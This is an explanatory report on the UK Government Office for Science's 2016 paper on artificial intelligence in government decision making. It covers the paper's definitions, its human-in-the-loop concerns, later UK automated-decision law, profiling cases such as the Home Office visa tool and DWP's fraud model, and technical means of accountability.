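# The UK Government Office for Science report on artificial intelligence and decision making (2016)

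## What is the report, and what did it mean by artificial intelligence?

In November 2016 the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials on science, published a paper of about 20 pages called *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making*. It introduced people in government to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. Most of it covers what such programs might do for the economy and public services, and who should answer for their results. *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017), from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the publication date as 9 November. Business Insider's *UK chief scientist*, a news story from that week, puts it on a Thursday, which would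 be the 10th.

### Authorship, origin and status

Sir Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser and head of GO-Science, signed the introduction with Mark Sedwill, then Permanent Secretary (the most senior civil servant) at the Home Office. Matt Hancock, the Minister for Digital and Culture, wrote the foreword. He compared the potential of AI to that of steam power in the nineteenth century and expected computers to take over more of the "filing, sifting and sorting" in office work, leaving people the more human parts of their jobs.

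An annex to the paper attributes its views to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Mark Walport, alone. The paper was not government policy, although it carries a minister's foreword and a permanent secretary's signature. Walport listed possible ways of governing AI, such as an ombudsman or certification for people who create algorithms, but added that none was then a policy proposal.

The adviser's views were not always clearly separate from the government's, though. Walport wrote that many experts saw government as having "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks that might arise". The business department had already used those exact words in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry to state the government's own position. It is unclear which draft used them first.

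In February 2016, Walport and Sedwill chaired a seminar on the law and ethics of AI at the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. They wrote that the seminar supplied the core of the paper and that they had deliberately limited the technical detail.

Other conversations followed in early 2016. Nesta, a foundation that promotes innovation, ran a closed workshop for scientists, social researchers, law professors and suppliers of AI to the public sector. The paper also drew on an evidence session on law and governance that the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, held for its review of machine learning. GO-Science talked to Michael Veale, who worked on machine learning and policy at University College London, to the machine intelligence group at Microsoft Research, to members of Cambridge University's Computing Laboratory, and to Pia Mancini,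 the founder of the online participation project DemocracyOS. Technical leaders in the Government Digital Service sent comments.

These meetings were meant to examine the legal and ethical problems of machine learning in government and to find steps that government could take. The experts argued that government also had to consider the safe use of AI in society at large, so the paper covers both. Its stated horizon is three to five years, or 2021 at the latest.

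The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which scrutinises GO-Science among other bodies, published two reports on similar subjects that year. In February, *The big data dilemma* (2016) recommended that the government set up a Council of Data Ethics, introduce criminal penalties for serious data protection breaches and act on the shortage of digital skills. In October, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) called for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, along with a leadership council for robotics and a long-delayed Digital Strategy.

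The committee had opened its AI inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and ended the inquiry by complaining of a lack of leadership. Walport's paper came out four weeks later but does not read as a reply. It mentions the committee only once, in a footnote on the data ethics council citing the February report.

### The definition and its contrasts

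Walport described AI in two ways that do not quite match. He first distinguished it from the automation of existing processes, saying that AI involves "setting an outcome and letting a computer program find its own way there". A few lines later he described it more generally as "the analysis of data to model some aspect of the world", with the model then used to predict possible future events. Such a model is a mathematical summary of patterns in past data. An email filter, one of his examples, uses a model of junk mail, built from earlier messages, to predict whether a new message is junk.

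The general description is broad enough to cover a statistician who fits a straight line to ten years of hospital admissions in order to plan next winter's beds. The Information Commissioner's Office quoted the definition a few months later and conceded that it "may not sound very different from standard methods of data analysis". The regulator then added what it thought was missing, which was that AI programs learn from data and adapt their outputs accordingly.

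Walport deliberately used "artificial intelligence" as an umbrella term. The techniques it covered had come out of statistics, computer science and cognitive psychology, and he noted that writers from these fields drew the line between "machine learning" and "machine intelligence" in different places. Businesses used other names, such as "data mining" and "predictive analytics". He thought an argument over terms would be a distraction, especially as many of the problems in the paper arise whatever the technique is called.

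This seems reasonable for a short paper addressed to officials, but it led to an inconsistency. The paper's box of current uses includes high-frequency trading programs that follow "pre-determined decision criteria", which is the kind of fast automation that Walport had distinguished from AI. The same box lists Netflix's film recommendations, the traffic predictions behind "smart motorways" and a Cornell University project that identified the calls of right whales.

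Within this broad category, the paper distinguishes between rules that people write and rules that a program learns. Walport's example of a written rule is a medical self-diagnosis guide, in a book or online, where certain combinations of answers lead to certain results. The same answers always give the same result, and a reader could in principle trace how the guide reached it. He described machine learning with a phrase from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, "computer programs that automatically improve with experience". He also called these programs algorithms that change in response to their own output, which is a little loose. In the most common kind of training, a program changes in response to the gap between its output and a known right answer, and many programs stop changing once training ends.

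Walport also distinguished supervised from unsupervised learning, using batches of photographs to illustrate both. In supervised learning, people label the examples first. Given photographs marked to show which ones contain a particular person, the program works out what distinguishes those photographs and then looks for the person in new ones. Walport summed this up as giving the computer a set of right answers and asking for more of the same. Supervised learning suits sorting, forecasting and spotting anomalies.

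In unsupervised learning, a program finds structure in unlabelled data. Given photographs of faces, for instance, it can group similar ones together and so estimate how many different people appear. Google News grouped stories about the same event in this way, and marketers used the method to divide customers into segments. The division into supervised and unsupervised learning omits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions. This is a noticeable gap, because reinforcement learning was essential to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. Walport himself cited AlphaGo as an example of a person learning new strategies from a machine.

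The distinction between simple probabilistic models and deep learning matters most for the rest of the paper. Many machine learning programs give a range of likely predictions, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, whereas a fixed rule would give a single answer. Walport thought people could understand the algorithms that produce such estimates. He considered deep learning different. It puts many layers of calculation between the input and the output, and each layer weighs and combines the numbers from the layer before, then passes on the result. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit the examples. An engineer can print out every multiplication, but none need correspond to a reason that a person would recognise or could dispute. Walport therefore concluded that the process "cannot be displayed in human-understandable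 terms".

"Cannot" was probably too strong. The Information Commissioner's Office said only that the reasons behind such decisions were very difficult to understand. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had told MPs in May that transparency is a matter of degree and depends on who is looking and how much detail they need (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, gave the same committee a more mundane explanation, that researchers had been chasing slightly better scores on well-defined problems and had left the interpretation of their algorithms as "a secondary goal". If Osborne was right, some of the opacity reflected where researchers had put their effort, and more work on interpretation could be expected to reduce it. Walport kept to his view. In an interview around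 June 2017 (GovInsider, *Britain's Science Chief on what we don't know about AI*), he said that nobody at DeepMind could explain exactly how AlphaGo had won, and that AI therefore served government best as an adviser.

### Productivity and jobs

The chapter on productivity is optimistic, but most of its figures measure something other than AI. Walport cited a forecast that the world market for robots and AI systems would grow from $58 billion in 2014 to $153 billion in 2020, and another that big data and internet-connected devices would bring the UK £240 billion in benefits between 2015 and 2020. A study of 500 British firms found that those that made better use of customer data were 8 to 13 per cent more productive, though good management may explain both. Companies surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey expected the combination of robotics, data and AI to raise their productivity by 26 per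 cent. Walport admitted that varying definitions made the growth of AI hard to estimate, and his own use of AI as an umbrella term probably added to the difficulty. The chapter's examples are more modest and have aged better: Ocado and Amazon planning delivery routes and warehouse space, law firms sifting court documents, and Google's email software drafting short replies.

Walport reported "little consensus" on jobs. He cited a study from the consultancy Deloitte as finding that automation would affect 35% of UK jobs over the next 10 to 20 years. He also cited an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that only 10% were at risk, with the tasks inside a further 25% likely to change considerably. The Deloitte figure was the work of Osborne and his Oxford colleague Carl Frey. Both the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and the Oxford Martin School (2016),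 where the two ran a research programme, give it as the share of jobs at *high risk* of automation, which is three and a half times the OECD's figure. The word "affect" hides this difference and makes the two studies appear to almost agree, because the OECD's 10% and 25% also add up to 35%. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte told the committee that the calculation considered only what the technology could do and ignored its cost and any resistance to it, so the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Walport also cited a survey in which American experts split 52 to 48 on whether AI and robotics would create more jobs than they displaced, and he warned that a degree would not necessarily protect anyone whose work was routine. Studies from 2026 are still mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*,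 found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found weaker permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations but no discernible fall in total headcount.

### What the definition leaves out

The report's definition of AI, which is based on modelling data and predicting events, does little to describe a machine that could take on almost any intellectual task. Walport did not discuss such general-purpose AI or the possibility that it could cause catastrophic harm. Newspaper readers had certainly heard of the idea, and Business Insider added warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking to its story about the report, though neither man's concerns appear in the report.

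In May, the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked Cotton-Barratt how close general-purpose machines were. He answered that it was very hard to be confident, but that in surveys of AI researchers, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He did not ask Parliament to legislate for human-level AI. He advised that because rules tend to stay in place once they are made, anyone writing rules for the simple systems of the day should check that they would still work for much more powerful ones. He also described early research on keeping the actions of such systems in line with human interests, and said that too few people were working on ways to verify what they do.

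Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave written evidence to the same inquiry in April 2016. His submission, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, recommended a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, then Walport, to monitor the long-term future of AI. Price wanted its long-term focus made explicit from the beginning because he expected nearer problems to push distant ones aside. The committee mentioned the debate over general AI, noted that nobody had yet built it, and recommended a commission with a broader remit, based elsewhere.

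The three-to-five-year horizon is a fair defence of Walport's silence on human-level AI, since hardly anyone in 2016 expected it by 2021, but it is a weaker answer to Cotton-Barratt's point about lasting rules. The paper comes closest to that point in its conclusion, where Walport wrote that any approach to governance must be able to adapt to "more advanced forms of artificial intelligence" and mentioned the problem of remaining accountable for autonomous software agents. He did not say what the more advanced forms might be. The systems of 2026 are very different from the sorting and predicting tools he described. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to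 27 hours.

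## How did it expect government to use machine learning and personal data?

By 2016, government departments were already using machine learning to sort public feedback on digital services and to identify land use on farms from satellite images. The Government Office for Science expected four further benefits. Services such as health and social care could anticipate demand and send staff and money where they would do the most good. Officials could use more data in their decisions and reduce fraud and error. Departments could better understand the groups they served. Decisions could become more transparent, because a computer can record the steps behind a decision or display the data it was based on.

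That last benefit is hard to reconcile with Walport's view that nobody can put the workings of deep learning into human terms. Unlike many paper files, a log can show which data went in and which score came out, but it can't show why the score was high.

Fraud detection, one of the benefits the 2016 report expected, is now a large part of what government does with these tools. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office, lists welfare fraud detection, child maintenance compliance and the choice of tax investigations among current public-sector uses. It also cites a Department for Work and Pensions estimate that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

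Walport thought government had "unique obligations that do not fall on private organisations". It has to be open about how it acts, follow due process and answer to citizens. The distinction is sound, if slightly overstated. Someone refused a visa can't apply elsewhere, as a customer turned down by a bank can, but data protection and discrimination law bind private firms too. Firms do not normally face judicial review, though, in which a court can quash a public body's decision as irrational. Campaigners used it in 2020 to challenge the Home Office over its visa algorithm.

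### The human in the loop

Walport expected departments to use AI mainly in an advisory role, to assemble data, identify questions for policy-makers and help write advice. He thought many decisions were unsuitable to hand over entirely to AI, and predicted that there would "always" be a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or approves the output before it takes effect.

He then explained why that person might achieve very little. If officials never question the machine's output, the decision is in practice automatic. If they do question it, others may think them reckless, especially when the decision turns out badly. Take a benefits officer looking at a claim that seems honest but carries a high risk score. It is safer for the officer to follow the score, whatever the merits of the claim, because the file will show an ignored warning if they pay a fraudulent claim, but will show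 that they followed the system if they refuse an honest one. Walport's only response was that departments would need to be transparent about AI's part in their decisions.

His "always" is no longer a safe description of the law, and may never have been. Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to prohibit, with exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing that had legal or similarly significant effects. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced it. An organisation may now make most such decisions without human involvement if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. If a decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the organisation still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

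So for many decisions, human involvement is now guaranteed only after the decision rather than before it, and only if the person affected asks. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making) distinguishes "human involvement", which happens while an organisation is making the decision and can take it outside the special rules, from "human intervention", which is a review afterwards. While the Act was still a bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it removed the right to meaningful human involvement from all decisions except those using sensitive data.

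The law addresses half of Walport's dilemma. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an official who approves everything does not make it a human decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the regulator already took this view under the old Article 22, and that Parliament has since written it into the statute. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, explains what "meaningful" requires. The reviewer must look at the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have both the authority and a real opportunity to change the result before it takes effect. This must happen for every decision, because occasional spot checks would leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

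None of these criteria addresses the other half of the problem, the fear of blame. An official with full authority to overrule a score may still have good reasons never to do so.

The standard also varies with who is deciding. Police may withhold the usual safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. A decision by the intelligence services does not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The decision would pass this test even if the officer never used that opportunity, although Walport would have called it automatic.

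The details may still change. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. The ICO described its guidance as a draft under consultation in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. It also plans a statutory code, and Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reported that the ICO was collecting evidence for the code on AI agents, programs that can book, buy or share data on someone's behalf.

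A legal requirement for human review does not ensure that reviewers catch errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from the available research that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. Self-reported figures cited by the ICO look more encouraging, with 84% of organisations that had adopted AI saying that they check its outputs and only 2% reporting no oversight. However, these figures do not measure how many mistakes the checks found.

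DWP has tried to avoid this dilemma in an unusual way, by hiding a model's advice from employees. Its Universal Credit Advances model scores requests for an advance, a payment to support new claimants until their first benefit arrives, and sends the riskiest to an employee. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, the employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model picked the case. The department also mixes in a control group of other requests. The employee can therefore hardly defer to the model or look reckless for going against it.

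This seems a better answer than telling reviewers to be independent-minded, but it covers only the cases that reach a reviewer. The department says a human always decides and calls this the "ultimate safeguard", yet the same assessment compares payment times with those of requests "approved automatically". A fraudulent request that the model scores as low risk may therefore go through unreviewed. That kind of error is less worrying for claimants, but it means that humans mainly review the requests the model scores as high risk.

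### Inference, consent and re-identification

Walport's main concern about personal data was that machine learning can infer private facts about a person from public data, such as their online behaviour or that of their friends, relatives and colleagues. One of the studies he cited, by Michal Kosinski and colleagues in 2013, predicted traits including sexual orientation and political views from the pages people had "liked" on Facebook.

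Such inferences make it hard to tell what a person has consented to. Someone who agrees to share a list of favourite films has not obviously agreed to reveal their politics, and may not know that one can be inferred from the other. Friends' data make this worse, because people who share nothing can still become predictable from what others share. Walport wrote that where deep learning infers details people did not intend to share, it "may not be clear whether consent has been obtained".

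His next paragraph opens by calling current protections "effective and well-established". The two statements can be partly reconciled, because consent is only one legal ground for using personal data. Public bodies often rely on others, such as carrying out an official task, so protection could work tolerably well while consent was in doubt. But one of the laws he had just listed, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, would not apply until May 2018, so nobody could yet know how effective it would be. He also wrote that understanding the opportunities and risks of more advanced AI would take trials and experiments, and it is hard to see how he could vouch for the protections before anyone had run those trials.

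For those trials he suggested "sandbox areas", controlled environments where government analysts could explore new techniques safely. An analyst could, for example, test a fraud model on old claims without stopping anyone's payments. The test would show how well the model sorts past cases, but much less about how busy officials treat its scores, which is the source of the human-in-the-loop problem.

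Re-identification means working out who someone is from data with the names removed. Suppose a health data set lists only age, district and date of treatment. If a local news story reports that a 93-year-old from the same district went to hospital on a given day, a reader who combines the two may know whose record it is. Each new public data set adds possible matches, and better software finds them faster. Walport pointed to the ICO's code of practice on anonymisation, but warned that a "remote" chance of re-identification could grow, so organisations would need to revisit their protections periodically. This warning is more careful than his remark about effective protections.

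The report's discussion of data covers privacy but not copyright in training material. Copyright later became a problem for the legal search company ROSS, one of the report's examples of productive AI. On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court ruled that ROSS's use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool was not fair use (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, November 2026). The ruling does not bind British courts, and the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI.

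### Profiling by race, nationality and address

Walport defined statistical profiling as using past data to predict the likely actions or qualities of different groups. He warned that it could unjustly stereotype people by ethnicity, lifestyle or residence. But he said, without citing a source, that public bodies in the UK "tend to avoid using race, nationality or address as criteria" so that they are not accused of unfair discrimination. He added that police more usually applied such predictions to districts than to individuals, though predicting by district is a way of using address.

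The Home Office was a large exception on nationality. Kelly, writing for the technology site Digit, reported that the department had graded visa applications red, amber or green for risk since 2015. Its "streaming tool" took the applicant's nationality into account. The tool was already in use when Sedwill, who headed the department's civil servants, signed the paper's introduction, though that does not prove he knew its criteria.

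The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, sought judicial review in June 2020 with the legal campaign group Foxglove. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from the charity's own barristers, describes their arguments. They argued that the use of nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They also called the tool irrational because it created a feedback loop in which applicants of a "suspect" nationality were more likely to be refused, and the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping that nationality on the suspect list. The barristers added that the tool encouraged confirmation bias in officials, a problem similar to the deference that worried Walport.

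No court ruled on any of this. The government's lawyers wrote on 3 August that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The suspension took effect on 7 August. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the redesign was due by 30 October and would include a review of the use of nationality in risk scores. The Home Office told the BBC that it did not accept Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people".

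Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool estimated how likely people in custody were to reoffend, to help officers decide who could join a rehabilitation scheme instead of facing prosecution. The force trained it on more than 100,000 custody events, using 34 predictors, including postcode. Postcode is a risky predictor because it partly reflects where police have patrolled. Heavier patrols produce more arrests, which can lead a program to rate residents as more dangerous. Durham later removed the postcode field.

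Walport may have been right about most public bodies, since two cases cannot show what they tend to do. But one of the exceptions was a national visa system, and he cited public bodies' supposed habit of avoidance as evidence that the risk of stereotyping could be mitigated.

### Bias learned from past decisions

Leaving out a sensitive field would not have solved the problem. Walport asked readers to imagine a university that trains a program on its past admissions in order to assess new applicants. If earlier selectors had marked down some kinds of applicant, consciously or not, the program would learn to do the same, even without data on race. If selectors had rejected many good candidates from certain schools, for example, the program could repeat the bias using only the name of the school.

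The example resembles a real case. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program written to imitate its selectors' earlier choices. The Commission for Racial Equality found in 1988 that the program had disadvantaged women and applicants with non-European names.

Walport wanted technologists to identify biases in their data and assess the effects. This is sensible, but it requires information about characteristics that he said public bodies tended to avoid. An organisation that doesn't record ethnicity cannot easily check whether its program treats ethnic groups differently.

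People often put the A-level grading algorithm of 2020 in the same category. When the pandemic stopped that summer's school-leaving exams in England, teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For most groups of pupils, Ofqual, the exams regulator, then set the spread of grades at each school based on the school's recent results, adjusted for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. The government abandoned the method on 17 August, four days after results day.

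As in the admissions example, past records held individuals back. An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a top grade because earlier pupils had not earned one. Pupils in very small groups kept their teachers' predicted grades, which tended to be generous, and this favoured private schools with small classes.

The mechanism was quite different, though. Walport's imagined program learns its rule from selectors' choices and picks up their prejudice by accident. Ofqual's staff wrote the main rules themselves and used past exam results instead of admissions decisions. They deliberately tied each school's grades to its past results, to keep national grades close to those of earlier years. In Walport's terms, their system was closer to ordinary automation than to machine learning. Searching the training data for hidden prejudice would have missed the main problem, which was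 a policy choice about whether a school's history should limit its pupils' grades.

### People who are wrongly flagged

Even a program free of such bias will profile some people wrongly. Walport compared this to medical tests, which always produce some false positives (healthy people who test positive) and some false negatives (sick people whom the test misses). He thought the public might find such errors hard to accept. When a program looks for something rare, the share of flagged people who are flagged wrongly can be higher than most people would expect.

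In an invented example, 1% of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A tool catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is 900 ÷ 5,850, or about 15%, compared with 1% for a claim picked at random. An official who refused every flagged claim would turn down 4,950 honest claimants to stop 900 fraudulent ones.

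DWP reports that its advances model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. If, hypothetically, 5% of requests were fraudulent, that would mean 15% of flagged requests were fraudulent, and most of the people flagged would again be honest.

The department's latest published fairness findings, from July 2025, cover requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. They compare how often the model flagged each group with how often a reviewer judged the flagged requests fraudulent. The model flagged claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and reviewers judged a larger share of their flagged requests fraudulent. DWP took this as a sign that the model was reflecting real risk. The model flagged some other age groups more often but was right less often, and DWP conceded that it was not working as well as expected for them.

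The model also flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals. According to the results section, reviewers refused the two groups' flagged requests at equivalent rates, but the later assessment lists foreign nationals among the groups whose referrals were less likely to be correct. Even if the rates were equivalent, the model would wrongly place a larger share of foreign nationals under suspicion. For example, if a model flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, and a third of the flags are right in each, it wrongly flags about 6.7% of the first group and 3.3% of the second.

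DWP judged that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. It found that the median delay for someone flagged and then approved was one day. That delay is short, but the figure excludes any honest claimant whom a reviewer wrongly refused. The assessment could not easily detect such cases, because it counted a flagged request as fraudulent when the reviewer refused it. If reviewers were harsher on some groups, the model would appear more accurate at flagging those groups than it was, which is the same problem as in Walport's admissions example.

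Age was the only characteristic protected by the Equality Act that the department could test. Too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions for it to test race or disability. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model was still in use in April 2026, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). In August the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, closed its inquiry into possible nationality discrimination. The IMA sought assurances from the department and took no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

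## What did it say about accountability and transparency?

Walport thought that because many AI processes are opaque, it is difficult for any one person to take direct responsibility for their results. People harmed by those results, such as a claimant whom a program wrongly flags, will still demand redress and compensation. He saw the challenge as setting up a system that could provide them.

### Who answers for a bad decision

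Negligence law compares a person's conduct with what a reasonable professional would have done in the same circumstances. Walport called current approaches "largely untested" for AI and doubted that this comparison was the right one. A program trained on hospital doctors' past decisions does roughly what doctors do, so it may meet the professional standard "by default", even where those doctors tended to be wrong.

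Sometimes nobody can tell that anything has gone wrong, which also makes it hard for the organisation to show that it took care and for the person harmed to bring a claim. Walport expected case law to develop as the courts gained experience. But courts gain experience only when people sue, and people won't sue if they don't know that a program harmed them. Early cases are more likely to come from visible failures, such as a driverless car crash, and judges would learn little from these about undetected errors in benefits scores.

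Walport still wanted clear lines of accountability. He suggested that a chief executive or other senior figure might have to be "ultimately accountable for the decisions made by algorithms", and thought that trust in AI was unlikely to last without a measure like this. Such a measure might encourage new kinds of liability insurance, or even make insurance a condition of using AI, at least in sensitive areas.

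Naming a senior person settles who is to blame for an error, but it doesn't help a claimant who can't show that there was one. Insurance doesn't either, because an insurer pays only when someone establishes a claim. Both measures help claimants indirectly. A chief executive who expects to answer for a program has a reason to test it and keep records, an insurer may insist on both, and a later claimant may find evidence in those records. Making the organisation prove that its decision was sound would help claimants more, but Walport did not discuss this.

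The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent adviser on ethics in public office, later took a similar view of senior responsibility. Lord Stunell, one of its members, summarised its findings in a House of Lords debate in February 2020, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Algorithms*. He said that senior leaders had to be prepared to answer for algorithmic systems, and that there had to be an appeals system if necessary. The appeals system matters more to the claimant above, who could use it to ask for a fresh decision without first proving that the program had failed.

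Walport also listed six measures that various authors and industry groups had proposed:

- certification for people who create algorithms, perhaps on the model of chartered professions
- a code of conduct for the use of AI
- clarity on liability for harm that results from AI
- an ombudsman to support citizens who challenge organisations using machine learning
- ethical review boards able to assess the harms and benefits to society of particular applications
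- an agreed approach to auditing processes that involve machine learning

He wrote that none of them was government policy at the time and that all deserved "further consideration and review". He did not rank them. The ombudsman looks the most useful for a claimant without evidence, since an ombudsman can usually demand files that the public would never see.

### Why publishing the code may not be enough

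Many experts believed that accountability depended on transparency, meaning openness about which algorithms an organisation uses, with what settings and data, and for what purpose. Walport saw four limits to this. Readers need some technical skill to understand what an organisation discloses. Disclosure can conflict with security or with commercial interests. It also makes it easier to game the system. For example, if a tax office announced that it checks expense claims above £5,000, many people would soon submit claims just below that amount. An organisation could reduce these serious problems by showing the code in private to a regulator with technical staff.

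Even if inspected privately, a copy of the code would not prove that the organisation used it in a particular decision, or that it behaves on real data as its programmers expect. Walport considered this the most fundamental limit. For example, a department could in good faith publish the current version of its scoring program when an older version had produced the disputed refusal. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making* (2017) made the related point that without the training data, it may be impossible to reproduce whatever caused a decision, and so to contest it.

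### Proving that a rule was followed

Walport thought computer scientists might be able to solve part of this problem by demonstrating "procedural regularity", meaning that an organisation applied the same previously announced rule in the same way to every case. He cited a February 2016 post by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll on a London School of Economics media policy blog. Kroll was more hopeful about computers than Walport, and argued that a program's decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats if its programmers write it to be inspected.

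*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article that was still in draft when Walport's paper came out, gives the full legal and technical argument. One of its examples of a computerised decision is choosing which taxpayers to audit, where publishing the rule would help cheats. Kroll outlined his method in a talk hosted by Microsoft. It combines a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here is how it could work for an invented rule that selects anyone whose expenses exceed 40% of income.

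1. Before any tax returns arrive, the tax office writes its rule, *f*, as a program. It combines *f* with a secret random number, *r*, to calculate a short code, *c* = Commit(*f*, *r*), and publishes *c*. Nobody can work out the rule from *c*, and the office cannot later pretend that *c* stood for a different rule.
2. A taxpayer reports an income of £40,000 and expenses of £18,000. Call these figures *x*. The expenses are 45% of income, so the rule gives the result *y* = "audit".
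3. The office produces a proof that it knows some *f* and *r* for which Commit(*f*, *r*) = *c* and *f*(*x*) = *y*. In words, the rule it sealed in advance, applied to this taxpayer's figures, leads to an audit.
4. The taxpayer, or software acting for them, checks the proof against *c*, *x* and *y*. The check reveals nothing about the rule beyond its result in this case. If an official had picked the taxpayer out of spite, against the rule, the office could not have produced a valid proof.

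Because everyone checks against the same *c*, the office can't secretly apply a different rule to its friends. This addresses Walport's complaint that published code may not be the code that made the decision, without making the rule easier to game.

The proof cannot show that the rule is fair or that the figures are right. A rule that selected everyone born in a particular country would pass, and so would the Home Office's use of nationality in visa applications, if officials applied it consistently. If the office had recorded £18,000 instead of £8,000, the calculation would still follow the rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), the researchers' summary of their own work, treats procedural regularity as a basis for investigating whether a system discriminates or breaks the law. A court could, for example, order the office to open the envelope in private and then judge the rule, knowing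 that it was the one in use.

The computation required is another obstacle, because the proof has to cover every operation in the calculation and deep learning involves a great many. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute described their own zero-knowledge system for machine learning as a first step, and had not yet extended it beyond logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method.

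Walport mentioned two other technical remedies more briefly. One was to use machine learning to look for inconsistent or anomalous results, such as two nearly identical applicants who receive different answers. This could catch erratic decisions, but not a program that consistently marks down the same group. The other was a distributed ledger, a record that many parties hold in common so that none can secretly alter it, which might track how an organisation uses an algorithm and the effects of that use. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* later combined such a ledger with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, so that the public could audit secret records under secret rules and nobody could backdate an entry. A ledger also preserves any mistakes people enter in it. Walport also expected the public to worry about using machines to hold other machines to account.

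### Outcomes or explanations?

All these tools examine an algorithm or its records, which Walport thought would never be enough. He wrote that studying an algorithm as it works with its data is more informative than studying it alone, and that studying both together with the people who use them is more informative still. His example was predictive policing, where officers' behaviour affects the arrest figures the program learns from.

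Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 200 offences a year. Police patrol North twice as heavily and make 80 arrests there, against 40 in South. An auditor who reads only the patrol program's code will find that it sends patrols where arrests are highest, which sounds reasonable. An auditor who also has the data can see that it will send twice as many patrols to North as to South. Only someone who also looks at what the officers do will discover that crime is the same in both districts and that the heavier patrols led to the extra arrests. A program could have this problem even with a flawless proof of procedural regularity.

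Walport concluded that studying a program's results, and the process that produced them, might be more useful than working out why it made a particular decision. Whether a system achieves its purpose, and whether that purpose is desirable, might matter as much as the technical details of the algorithm. For the police program, this means asking whether crime fell and whether patrols should be distributed that way.

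This advice is useful to an auditor but less useful to the person affected by a decision. A benefits program might make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced and still refuse a woman's claim because it had counted her wages twice. A short explanation that gave her income as the reason might let her find the error quickly.

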